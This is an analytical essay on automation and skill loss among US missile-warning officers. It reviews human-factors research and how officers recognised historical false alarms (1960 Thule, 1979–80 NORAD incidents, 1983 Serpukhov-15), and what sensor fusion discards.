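# Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and the loss of raw-data skills among missile-warning officers

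## What a warning officer sees, and what it means to be out of the loop

The United States watches around the clock for nuclear missile attack, using infrared satellites and large ground radars. Computers process the sensor data, and people on duty judge whether a reported launch is real and whether it threatens North America. These people are warning officers, whatever their rank. Some are sensor-site crews, who work at a radar or satellite ground station. Others are command-post officers, who work at the headquarters that receive the crews' reports.

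Software now does much of the work between the sensor and the officer's judgement, and military planners want it to do more. Research on pilots and plant operators suggests that people who supervise automation tend to lose track of what it is doing and, over the years, lose the ability to do its work themselves. That would matter a good deal in missile warning, where part of the officer's job is to catch the software's mistakes. The hardest case is an officer who receives only a fused assessment, meaning one conclusion that software has drawn from several sensors, such as a count of incoming missiles. Earlier crews caught false warnings by checking what the sensors had picked up, and an officer who sees only the fused assessment may not be able to do the same.

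### One launch, step by step

Suppose Russia launches an intercontinental missile at North America. The flight takes about thirty minutes, and the first sign of it is heat. The AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US military teaching text, describes how the older generation of American warning satellites detects that heat. The satellite turns once every ten seconds, sweeping an array of more than 6,000 detector cells across the Earth. A cell that passes over an infrared source produces a signal proportional to the source's intensity. Electronics on board amplify the signal, digitise it and send it to the ground. At this stage the data contain only a bright spot of a certain strength at a certain place, which has yet to be identified as a missile. The spot appears again on the next sweep if the source is still burning.

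The newer Space Based Infrared System satellites also carry a more accurate sensor that crews can point at a chosen region, but the division of labour is much the same. "All it really does is collect IR photons," Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Davenport, who commanded the squadron operating the system, said in C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021). A crew of about 25, most of them enlisted, interprets the data at a ground station in Colorado. When Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq in January 2020, the crew could tell what class of missile they were and where they were heading, and it telephoned the warning out in half the time the rules allow.

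It is harder to determine how much of the interpreting the crew does and how much the software does. According to the AU Space Primer, computers at the older ground stations extracted the significant readings and produced an event message "either automatically or via operator intervention", and a crew evaluated the data before releasing it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe alerts that software generates by itself once the readings cross a preset threshold, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic path.

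Identifying a missile launch from infrared signals takes some judgement, because missiles are not the only source of them. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, explained that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals, and that a system sensitive enough to miss no launch will pick up many of them. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine before the third of the new high-orbit satellites went up put the totals for a typical year at over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest".

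Several minutes after launch, the missile comes within range of a northern radar at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska or Fylingdales in England. These radars use fixed arrays of small antennas instead of a moving dish, and computers can shift the beam electronically in milliseconds. The computers work out a track from successive echoes, then use it to estimate the point of impact. The site crew reports the result but does not decide whether the country is under attack. Stars and Stripes' *Atop the world* recounts that the Thule crew passes its report to Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where others make that decision.

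Cheyenne Mountain is the warning centre of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command. It receives both the satellite report and the radar track. Software removes duplicate messages and matches the reports to one another. Officers characterise the event and recommend an assessment, and NORAD's commander judges whether the event threatens North America. The assessment then goes to both governments, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces.

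Doubtful reports led to conferences between the command posts, at up to three levels. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, a missile display conference brought together the duty officers, a threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have added the President. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four reports reached a threat assessment conference between the start of 1979 and mid-1980, and none had ever reached a missile attack conference, so people were dismissing possible warnings more than once a week.

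Strategic Command's official names for the steps come from a 2011 instruction, possibly superseded since, which Hayes (2026) quotes at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means identifying an event such as a launch against background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means analysing the event to tell whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres. The instruction does not specify who does the detecting, since "the sensor system and or operator" may release a notification. It also states that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings. For nuclear warning, the instruction requires "unambiguous" information, a standard that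 Hayes thinks has little to do with the degraded information officers get in practice.

### Two kinds of physics

The main safeguard against a false warning is a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics should confirm an attack. The satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, and the radar detects an echo from a solid object. One natural cause is unlikely to fool both, because solar glare that resembles a motor's heat returns no echo, and orbiting debris that returns an echo has no burning motor. Two infrared satellites viewing the same spot from different angles, which Strategic Command calls stereo coverage, locate a launch better than one can, but they do not satisfy the rule because the same source of heat could mislead both.

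Accounts differ on how strict the dual phenomenology rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with the system Hart and Goldwater examined, in which infrared detections started the warning process and a false report from one radar had led to a threat assessment conference. Procedures may have tightened since 1980, but it still seems safer to treat the rule as a guide to when to believe a warning than to assume it keeps single-sensor warnings from reaching officers. Satellites may also report an intercontinental missile several minutes before any radar can detect it. Sensor coverage is imperfect too. The instruction that Hayes analyses gives a sensor system the top rating, green, when it covers 75 percent of the threat area.

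### What counts as raw data

Raw data is sensor output that software has not yet interpreted. Few officers ever see raw data in this strict sense. Processing begins at the detector and continues to the command post, so it helps to think of the data in layers, each of which discards some information from the one before.

| Layer | Infrared satellite | Radar | Who mainly works with it |
|---|---|---|---|
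| Image or echo | Brightness at each point on each sweep | Energy returned from each beam | Site software, and site crews to some extent |
| Detection | A spot bright enough to stand out | An echo strong enough to stand out | Site crews |
| Track | The spot's movement over time | The object's position and speed over time | Site crews |
| Typed event | A launch of a given class, place and heading | A number of objects with predicted impact points | Site crews send it, command centres receive it |
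| Fused assessment | One count or threat judgement from all sensors | The same | Command-post officers |

The right-hand column is approximate, because the screens themselves are secret and the division has shifted over time. The best public description of who received what dates from 1980. Hart and Goldwater found that the satellites and the coastal radars that look for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four major command posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of the same data. A duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. Data from all the other sensors, including the northern radars that watch for intercontinental missiles, went only to NORAD, so for part of the threat the other posts already relied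 on NORAD's merged result.

Even the direct display showed computed results. Hart and Goldwater call the two feeds "separate computations", and the direct one gave officers sensor indications, simple signals that showed whether a particular satellite or radar had detected missiles, separate from any combined result. Popular accounts blur the difference between these indications and raw data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, for example, describes officials reviewing "the raw data" during the false alert of June 1980. The distinction matters because anyone can read a sensor indication of zero, but telling a rocket plume from a glare in the infrared data takes training.

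### Out of the loop

The classic argument about how automation affects the people who supervise it comes from industry. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both tasks require abilities that the operator gained by doing the work. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and knowledge of how the plant behaves is harder to recall when the operator seldom needs it. An operator in control also keeps a mental picture of the plant's current state, which consists more of predictions and decisions than of readings and takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get the feel of the process. An intercontinental missile's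 whole flight lasts half an hour, and a commander whom the duty officers call into a conference partway through has less time than that.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. More fundamentally, Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.

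For missile warning that conclusion may be too strong. An officer who doubts a fused count does not have to redo the fusion, since it can be enough to check whether the radars have detected anything at all. Bainbridge allowed for something similar, saying that a person monitoring a computer can still judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She also passed on a suggestion that control rooms keep direct-wired displays for the main information and use software displays for the detail. The command posts of 1980 had a rough equivalent, with a sensor feed beside NORAD's computed one. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper and argued that nobody has yet solved the problems it raised.

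In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk given at NASA, Wickens (2021) uses "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" to mean people's poor response when automation unexpectedly fails. Wickens divides it into problems with noticing, understanding and skill. People fail to notice the failure because they have stopped checking a system that is usually right. They fail to understand it because they remember poorly what they did not do themselves, and because the machine seldom shows what it is doing or why. They have lost their skill because the machine has been doing the task for them. Wickens adds that the response is worst the first time the automation fails, when nobody expects it.

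Noticing and understanding are both parts of situation awareness, a concept developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. It covers perceiving what is happening, grasping what it means and anticipating what comes next. Endsley's slides for the firm SA Technologies divide the out-of-the-loop problem more simply, into lost skills and lost situation awareness. Skill decay, however, happens only to someone who once had the ability. An officer who trained with the automation from the start may never have acquired it, in which case a refresher course would have no earlier skill to restore.

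The theory of out-of-the-loop performance, which concerns pilots and plant operators, is an awkward fit for missile-warning officers, who have no aircraft to fly or valves to turn. For them, taking over can only mean forming a judgement from whatever other evidence there is. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley define the field widely enough to include this, since they count detecting a critical event and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work. The theory fits some officers better than others. Satellite crews get constant practice at reading real launches, though not at recognising a false mass attack. Davenport told C4ISRNET that the squadron had detected about 1,000 missiles in 2020. Command-post officers, further up the chain, have less contact with the sensor data and so less chance to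 learn from it.

How far out of the loop a person is depends on what the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation depends on which stages are automated and how much of the work the machine does at each. Wickens gives the example of a cockpit aid for avoiding collisions, which can show the pilot every nearby aircraft or only the one most likely to be a threat. Neither version tells the pilot what to do, but the second does much of the assessing. Similarly, a warning officer who sees a fused missile count has less left to assess than one who sees separate sensor readings.

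Automation in missile warning is mainly in the first two stages. Machines gather data and increasingly analyse it, while people make the decision. Official plans would automate more of the analysis. General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising data collection, processing and decision support, with human judgement remaining final in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and colleagues infer from such statements that warning systems will use AI to fuse sensor data and cut false alarms, though they rely on public hints about a largely classified system. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports similar interest in China and warns that it could undermine dual phenomenology there. Keeping a human at the decision stage is a limited safeguard if that person's only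 evidence is the output of the analysis stage.

### What it takes to catch the machine's error

An officer who is to catch a false assessment needs four things together, and lacking any one of them is enough to fail.

Verification means checking a conclusion against the data behind it or against a separate source. An officer can do this only with access to independent evidence. The evidence might come from a second display or a telephone line to a site crew, as long as it does not simply repeat the machine's conclusion.

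The officer also has to pay attention to that evidence. A sensor feed on a side screen doesn't help if everyone has stopped looking at it because the machine's assessments have been correct for months. Following a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence is called automation bias.

Skill is the ability to read the evidence once it is on the screen, and how much an officer needs depends on the layer. An officer needs little skill to read a blank radar display but a great deal to read an ambiguous infrared track.

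Finally, an officer must be ready to act on evidence against the machine. Wickens's three breakdowns do not cover this readiness. An officer may notice the discrepancy, understand it and read the data correctly, but still accept the machine's answer because only minutes remain and dismissing a real attack would be the worse mistake.

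## How earlier crews recognised false alarms

People who worry about lost raw-data skills assume that earlier crews had those skills and used them to catch false alarms. Popular histories support this assumption. In the PBS account, officers found no missiles in the raw data in November 1979 or June 1980. If officers caught those errors by interpreting infrared or radar returns, people without their training would probably have missed them. But if they only noticed that a sensor display was blank, or phoned another command post, almost anyone with the same display and telephone could have done it.

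Whether raw sensor data can expose a false alarm depends partly on where the fault entered. Test data or a broken chip corrupts a warning after the sensors have collected their data, so those data are still correct and give anyone who can access them a good check. But the moon or a falling piece of rocket is a real object that the sensors detect, and the error is in how software or people interpret the signal. Checking the sensor data again then turns up the same misleading signal.

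### Test data on the live system

Shortly before nine on the morning of 9 November 1979, warning displays at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed a simulated mass Soviet missile attack as if it were real. According to Smith's later military article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, testers meant to run the simulation on an offline backup system but ran it on the operational one. Reporters heard at the time that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because nobody could explain how the simulated attack had passed from a computer test to the live display. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether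 a person, the computer or both had been at fault.

The fullest account of how officers recognised the error comes from a memo to President Carter by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. Odom (1979), military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to him in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's own staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. This is understandable, since the scenario's designers wanted it to look like an attack. Calling NORAD would not have helped officers elsewhere, because the false data had entered through NORAD's computer.

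SAC and the Pentagon had direct sensor feeds, and in less than sixty seconds officers at both places had found anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were both working normally. The satellites had produced no data to match the launches on the screen, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that NORAD's display showed on the way.

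Brown's remark that the sensors were operating normally matters because a blank display can mean either an empty sky or a failed sensor. An officer therefore has to know whether the sensor is working. Finding that out takes some knowledge of the system, or a call to the site, but no skill at reading infrared images. As far as Brown's memo shows, there were no returns to read. What PBS calls a review of the raw data seems to have been a comparison of one full display with several empty ones.

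Brown said it took less than six minutes to reach a conclusive judgement. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. During that time, at least ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off. The President was not aboard.

Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, described similar news reaching the White House in his memoir. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected a launch. The National Security Archive dates the story to November 1979, but the hour better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980.

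The comparison was easy because the sensors were detecting no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that the false alarm would have been much more serious if the radars had been detecting unrelated launches at the time. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the simulation had run during that launch, the sensor displays would not have been blank, and someone would have had to work out which tracks were real and where they were going.

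Test data got into the live system at least twice more that month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes the two cases. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day an operator in Australia, following mistaken instructions, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. Staff recognised both errors at once and hardly needed the sensors, because a general was supervising each test and all the participants had received 72 hours' notice of the 6 March test. The main difference from November was that people knew a test was in progress.

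### The faulty chip of 1980

A fault in NORAD's communications equipment caused three more false warnings, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous stream of messages to prove that the lines were open. As Hart and Goldwater explain, these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's results into message form, contained a faulty integrated circuit that replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The errors were random and differed between command posts, so 000 might become 002 or 200.

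NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed correct, but at the time NORAD had no way to see what it was transmitting. The posts that relied on it saw false numbers. This was the reverse of the situation in November, and a telephone call to NORAD was now a good check.

Some doubt remains about whether the chip caused the false alarms. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, points out that stray 2s do not explain the display of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or 6 missiles on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. But nobody disputes that the error arose downstream of the sensors, which had detected nothing.

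The alarm of 28 May lasted six seconds and no one acted on it, but the one on 3 June lasted half an hour. Podvig reconstructed the second alarm from Hart and Goldwater, Brown's memo to Carter on the three alarms (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. These accounts differ on some steps, and only Hart and Goldwater mention the first telephone call. The times below are Eastern Daylight Time.

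| Time | On the displays | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's display cleared | NORAD reported all clear; SAC crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
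| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all already landed | Pentagon called a missile display conference; NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | Pentagon raised this to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
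| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

For the supposed submarine attack, SAC's display of NORAD's result showed 200 missiles, while its display of the direct sensor feed showed none. According to the Department of Defense memo, the sensor indications were on the same boards as the computed numbers, so an officer did not have to look for the contrary evidence.

SAC officers could make only part of this comparison for the 2,020 intercontinental missiles that appeared at 2:31. Their display attributed the missiles to the northern radars, which reported only to NORAD. Podvig concludes that SAC had no direct sensor signal to compare with this number, which may slightly overstate the case. Hart and Goldwater describe the satellites as reporting directly to SAC, and the satellites should have detected land-based launches as well as submarine ones. An officer could still have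 asked why no satellite had detected any of the 2,020 launches, but could not have checked the radar result without phoning NORAD.

Hart and Goldwater draw on interviews with Air Force personnel for their explanation of how the command posts saw through the error. They list three observations:

- The sensors gave no indication that they had detected any missiles.
- The numbers from NORAD did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce.
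- The command posts were receiving significantly different indications from one another.

None of these observations required anyone to look at an infrared image or a radar echo. The simplest was the blank sensor indication, which an officer had to look at, believe and understand.

Recognising the illogical pattern took more knowledge. In a real attack the satellites should report first, the coastal radars next, and the northern radars several minutes later. Numbers that jumped from 2 to 200, vanished, and came back as a different kind of missile did not fit that order. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 warheads already down, which the people reading it had good reason to doubt. This expertise concerned how attacks unfold, so an officer could apply it to the fused count without seeing any sensor data. Officers could notice the disagreement between command posts just by talking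 to one another.

The observations about pattern and disagreement would have helped little in November 1979, because the simulated attack was coherent and several command posts received the same false picture at once. Only the blank sensor indications showed that the attack was not real. Sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment was therefore the evidence that worked in both years.

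The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. The direct sensor displays again showed no attack. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), duty officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference, though some SAC crews started their engines.

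### What the officers believed and what they did

Brown assured Carter that duty officers had been aware "from the beginning that the situation was probably a false alarm" because there were no sensor indications. Podvig is more critical of the officers, arguing that they "still put a lot of weight" on a screen of random numbers even though they had satellite and radar data showing no attack.

Brown wrote to the President days after the event, partly to reassure him, and was describing what other people had thought. Hart and Goldwater, who had the interviews to draw on, make a slightly weaker claim, that all the command posts reached the conclusion "within minutes". But Brown also called the situation very serious and admitted that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers.

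Podvig relies on what the officers did. SAC sounded its alarm two minutes into each incident, including the one on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. That afternoon SAC also kept its alert going for thirteen minutes after the conference had ended. This is weaker evidence of what the officers believed than it seems, because an officer who was fairly sure that the warning was false would still have sounded the alarm. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of attack, and Brown noted that SAC did so even when it knew the data to be ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, because bombers have very few minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse.

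The threat assessment conference at 2:49 on 3 June is better evidence for Podvig. NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, and it is odd to end an incident with a step that causes an airborne command post to take off. Brown's memo suggests instead that the Pentagon wanted a formal assessment from NORAD and that the conference was the way to get one.

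Brown and Podvig can both be right. The officers seem to have suspected very early that the numbers were false, but their procedures still allowed the numbers to determine what happened next. Podvig observes that the checklists had no entry for an officer who did not trust the display and could not explain its behaviour. On 3 June the officers had independent evidence, were paying attention to it and could read it, yet it still took 33 minutes to stop acting on the false warning. Their doubts did have some effect, since SAC's bombers never left their parking places and nobody called the conference that would have brought in the President.

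Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. They noted "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown, too, worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. An officer who learns to distrust the machine's number needs a way to tell when it is correct, and in 1980 that was again the direct sensor display.

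The changes that followed made comparison an official step. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC's duty officer now had instructions, under most conditions, to compare data directly from the warning sensors with the data from NORAD before alerting the force. NORAD's talking paper describes a related rule that SAC would not raise its posture until it had either a statement of NORAD's confidence or direct sensor data. The command posts opened permanent voice circuits to identify false displays quickly. NORAD installed a screen that showed what it was sending out, and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. The new instruction for SAC depended on the duty officer continuing to have two sets of data to compare.

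### The moon and the falling rocket

When the fault is in the sensing, the sensor display agrees with the warning, so a glance at it will not help. This happened on 5 October 1960, when the Thule radar received echoes from the moon. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals from Thule reached NORAD as a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent. The radar was meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning of an attack, according to the Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*.

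NORAD had little to check the warning from Thule against. Thule was the first of three planned northern sites, and the infrared warning satellites were not launched until 1970. Time, in a review of a television programme that re-created the night, reports that officers noticed the computers' results gave no point of origin for the objects and no predicted point of impact. A missile's path, traced backwards and forwards, meets the ground at both ends, and these paths did not. NORAD's commander decided that it was not an attack.

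The officers were interpreting a computed track rather than the echo itself. The echo's delay was a clue, because a radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, compared with a few hundredths of a second for a missile within range. Time's account does not mention anyone on duty using it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York that week for the United Nations, which made an attack implausible, though it is hard to know how much this influenced anyone's judgement. It is also unclear how dangerous the incident was. In Time's version, some of the staff were thinking of advising Washington to retaliate, whereas the National Security Archive describes a report that people quickly understood to be false.

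The case of 3 October 1979 is better documented because the Pentagon's command centre brought Odom into the threat assessment conference by telephone at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar was at Mount Hebo in Oregon, and the missile was expected to land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called a higher conference to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

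One reason came from comparing sensors and the other from waiting for the impact, and neither required reading the radar return. The duty officer could wait because the warning concerned a single missile heading for empty ocean, whereas waiting for the impact in a mass attack means accepting the damage.

Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The phrase was accurate, but it meant only that the equipment was working and had detected something, not that anyone knew it was a missile. Two days later, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that there was no evidence of a malfunction. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and it too had detected a real object, a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

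Hart and Goldwater attribute the Mount Hebo report to a rocket body in a low orbit that was close to decay. On 5 October, however, Odom wrote that further investigation had made a decaying object seem less likely, because the radar's software should have distinguished such objects from missiles, and that the cause might never be known. The radar was an old type with a poor reputation. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, quotes an Air Force review that classed it as a failure without finding the main cause. After two days, investigators still could not settle what the radar had tracked, so it seems unlikely that a better-trained officer could have done so in five minutes, and a second sensor was more useful here than skill at reading the first.

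### Serpukhov-15

Soviet operators certainly examined the evidence behind the computer's conclusion in one case. Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, was the command centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

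Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Soviet satellites watched the missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and a long stretch of air would weaken stray sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that at the moment of the alarm the satellite on watch, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in a line. Clouds high enough to be above most of the air could then have reflected bright sunlight into the infrared sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted more launches. The paper presents this as a likely explanation, and it is consistent with the finding of an official commission, which reportedly blamed software that had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

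Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a computer processed the satellite data automatically and produced an assessment. Operators could also look at the visual picture from the satellite's sensors. After the alarm, the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They then checked the picture, which did not confirm the launches.

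That picture was close to raw data, and only someone who knew what a launch should look like could interpret it. It came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it could not count as a second kind of sensor in the sense of dual phenomenology. It was independent only of the algorithm that had raised the alarm, which was useful because the mistake was apparently in the algorithm. The strength of the evidence is also unclear, because "did not confirm" might mean that the operators saw the missile fields clearly and there were no plumes, or that they could not make out much at all. Only a clear view would have been good grounds for calling the alarm false.

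Petrov also had reasons that didn't depend on the picture. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. He expected any American attack to be massive, and later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. Some accounts don't mention the picture. Forden and colleagues attribute the decision to the small number of missiles, and PBS adds only that commanders may have been wary of a new system.

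One way to separate these influences is to ask what Petrov would have done if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, a possibility that PBS raises. He could not have argued from the small number of launches, and would have had only the picture, his distrust of a new system and his sense that war was unlikely that night. We cannot know whether that would have been enough, but much would have depended on how clear the picture was.

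The evidence for all this is thin. According to Podvig, there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents, and most of what historians know comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews years later, after an investigation that he believed had tried to make him a scapegoat, so he had some reason to stress his own judgement. The accounts also conflict. PBS reports that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, while Podvig finds that the alarm had probably gone up the whole chain automatically. Podvig thinks that officers higher up would have recognised it as false even without Petrov's report.

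Soviet operators' distrust of their equipment was an advantage. Podvig writes that they widely regarded the warning systems as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. People are more willing to act against a machine that is often wrong, so a more reliable system would have given Petrov less reason for doubt.

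### How often anyone read the returns

In these incidents, command-post officers mostly compared one source with another or used what they knew about tests, attacks and politics. At Thule they found a flaw in a computed track. There is little evidence that officers studied raw data, as is popularly supposed. Serpukhov-15 is the only case in which operators demonstrably turned to a sensor picture, and it is uncertain how much the picture influenced the decision. The other methods rely on skills that are easier to keep than the ability to tell a rocket plume from a sunlit cloud. They still depend on having a source that the fault has not affected, and the value of that source depends on how independent it really is.

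Reading sensor data probably mattered more than these incidents suggest. They are the ones that reached the top of the system and left papers or interviews behind, and sensor-site crews hardly figure in them. According to Hart and Goldwater, all 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 followed either a physical phenomenon that the sensors had picked up or a change in the sensors' set-up. When the cause was a physical signal, somebody had to decide what it was, and that work probably relied on interpreting returns far more than handling the famous alarms did. Nobody has published a study of how it was done.

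No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so the record also contains no failures to compare with the successes. In the American incidents of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensor displays were empty, which is the easiest reading to interpret. By contrast, the crews of the Patriot batteries in 2003 and the cruiser Vincennes in 1988 had a real aircraft on their screens and had to decide what it was.

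| Incident | Where the fault entered | Independent evidence | What settled it | Did officers interpret returns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar detected the moon; computers treated it as missiles | Almost none | No launch or impact points in the computed tracks | Partly, from computed tracks |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Radar probably tracked a falling rocket body as a missile | Other radars | No second radar confirmed it; impact time was passing | No |
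| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's computer | Direct satellite and radar feeds | Working sensors showed nothing | No, they compared displays |
| Two tests, March 1980 | Test data passed as real | Knowledge that tests were under way | Supervisors recognised the error | No |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | NORAD's outgoing messages | Direct feeds, NORAD's own display, other command posts | Blank sensors, illogical numbers, conflicting displays | No, they compared displays |
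| Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | Software probably took reflected sunlight for launches | Visual picture from the same satellite | Picture did not confirm; few missiles; distrust of a new system | Yes, to an uncertain extent |

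## What is lost when sensor readings are merged

Officers recognized the attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 as false because their boards showed sensor indications beside the computed missile count. If software had merged the two into one number, they would have had nothing to compare. Merging spares an officer from having to sort thousands of bright spots and echoes, nearly all of them harmless, in a few minutes. But every step from the detector to the final count discards information, and an officer may need some of it to catch a mistake.

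### From a bright spot to a missile count

The first information lost is any signal too weak to pass the detection threshold. A detector produces a little noise even when nothing is there, so software keeps only the readings that stand out from it. Lowering the threshold lets the software detect dimmer missiles but also admits a lot of noise. Wherever the threshold is set, the software discards a reading just below it as completely as a reading of zero.

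The amount lost can change even when no one touches the setting. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)* describes a fault in the early satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), the older American warning system. Their sensors slowly warmed up in orbit until background radiation from the satellite itself hid the targets. A crew would want to know about that before trusting a blank screen. The newer Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) calculates the weakest signal it can detect in each area, according to the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses, but this helps a command-post officer only if someone passes the information on.

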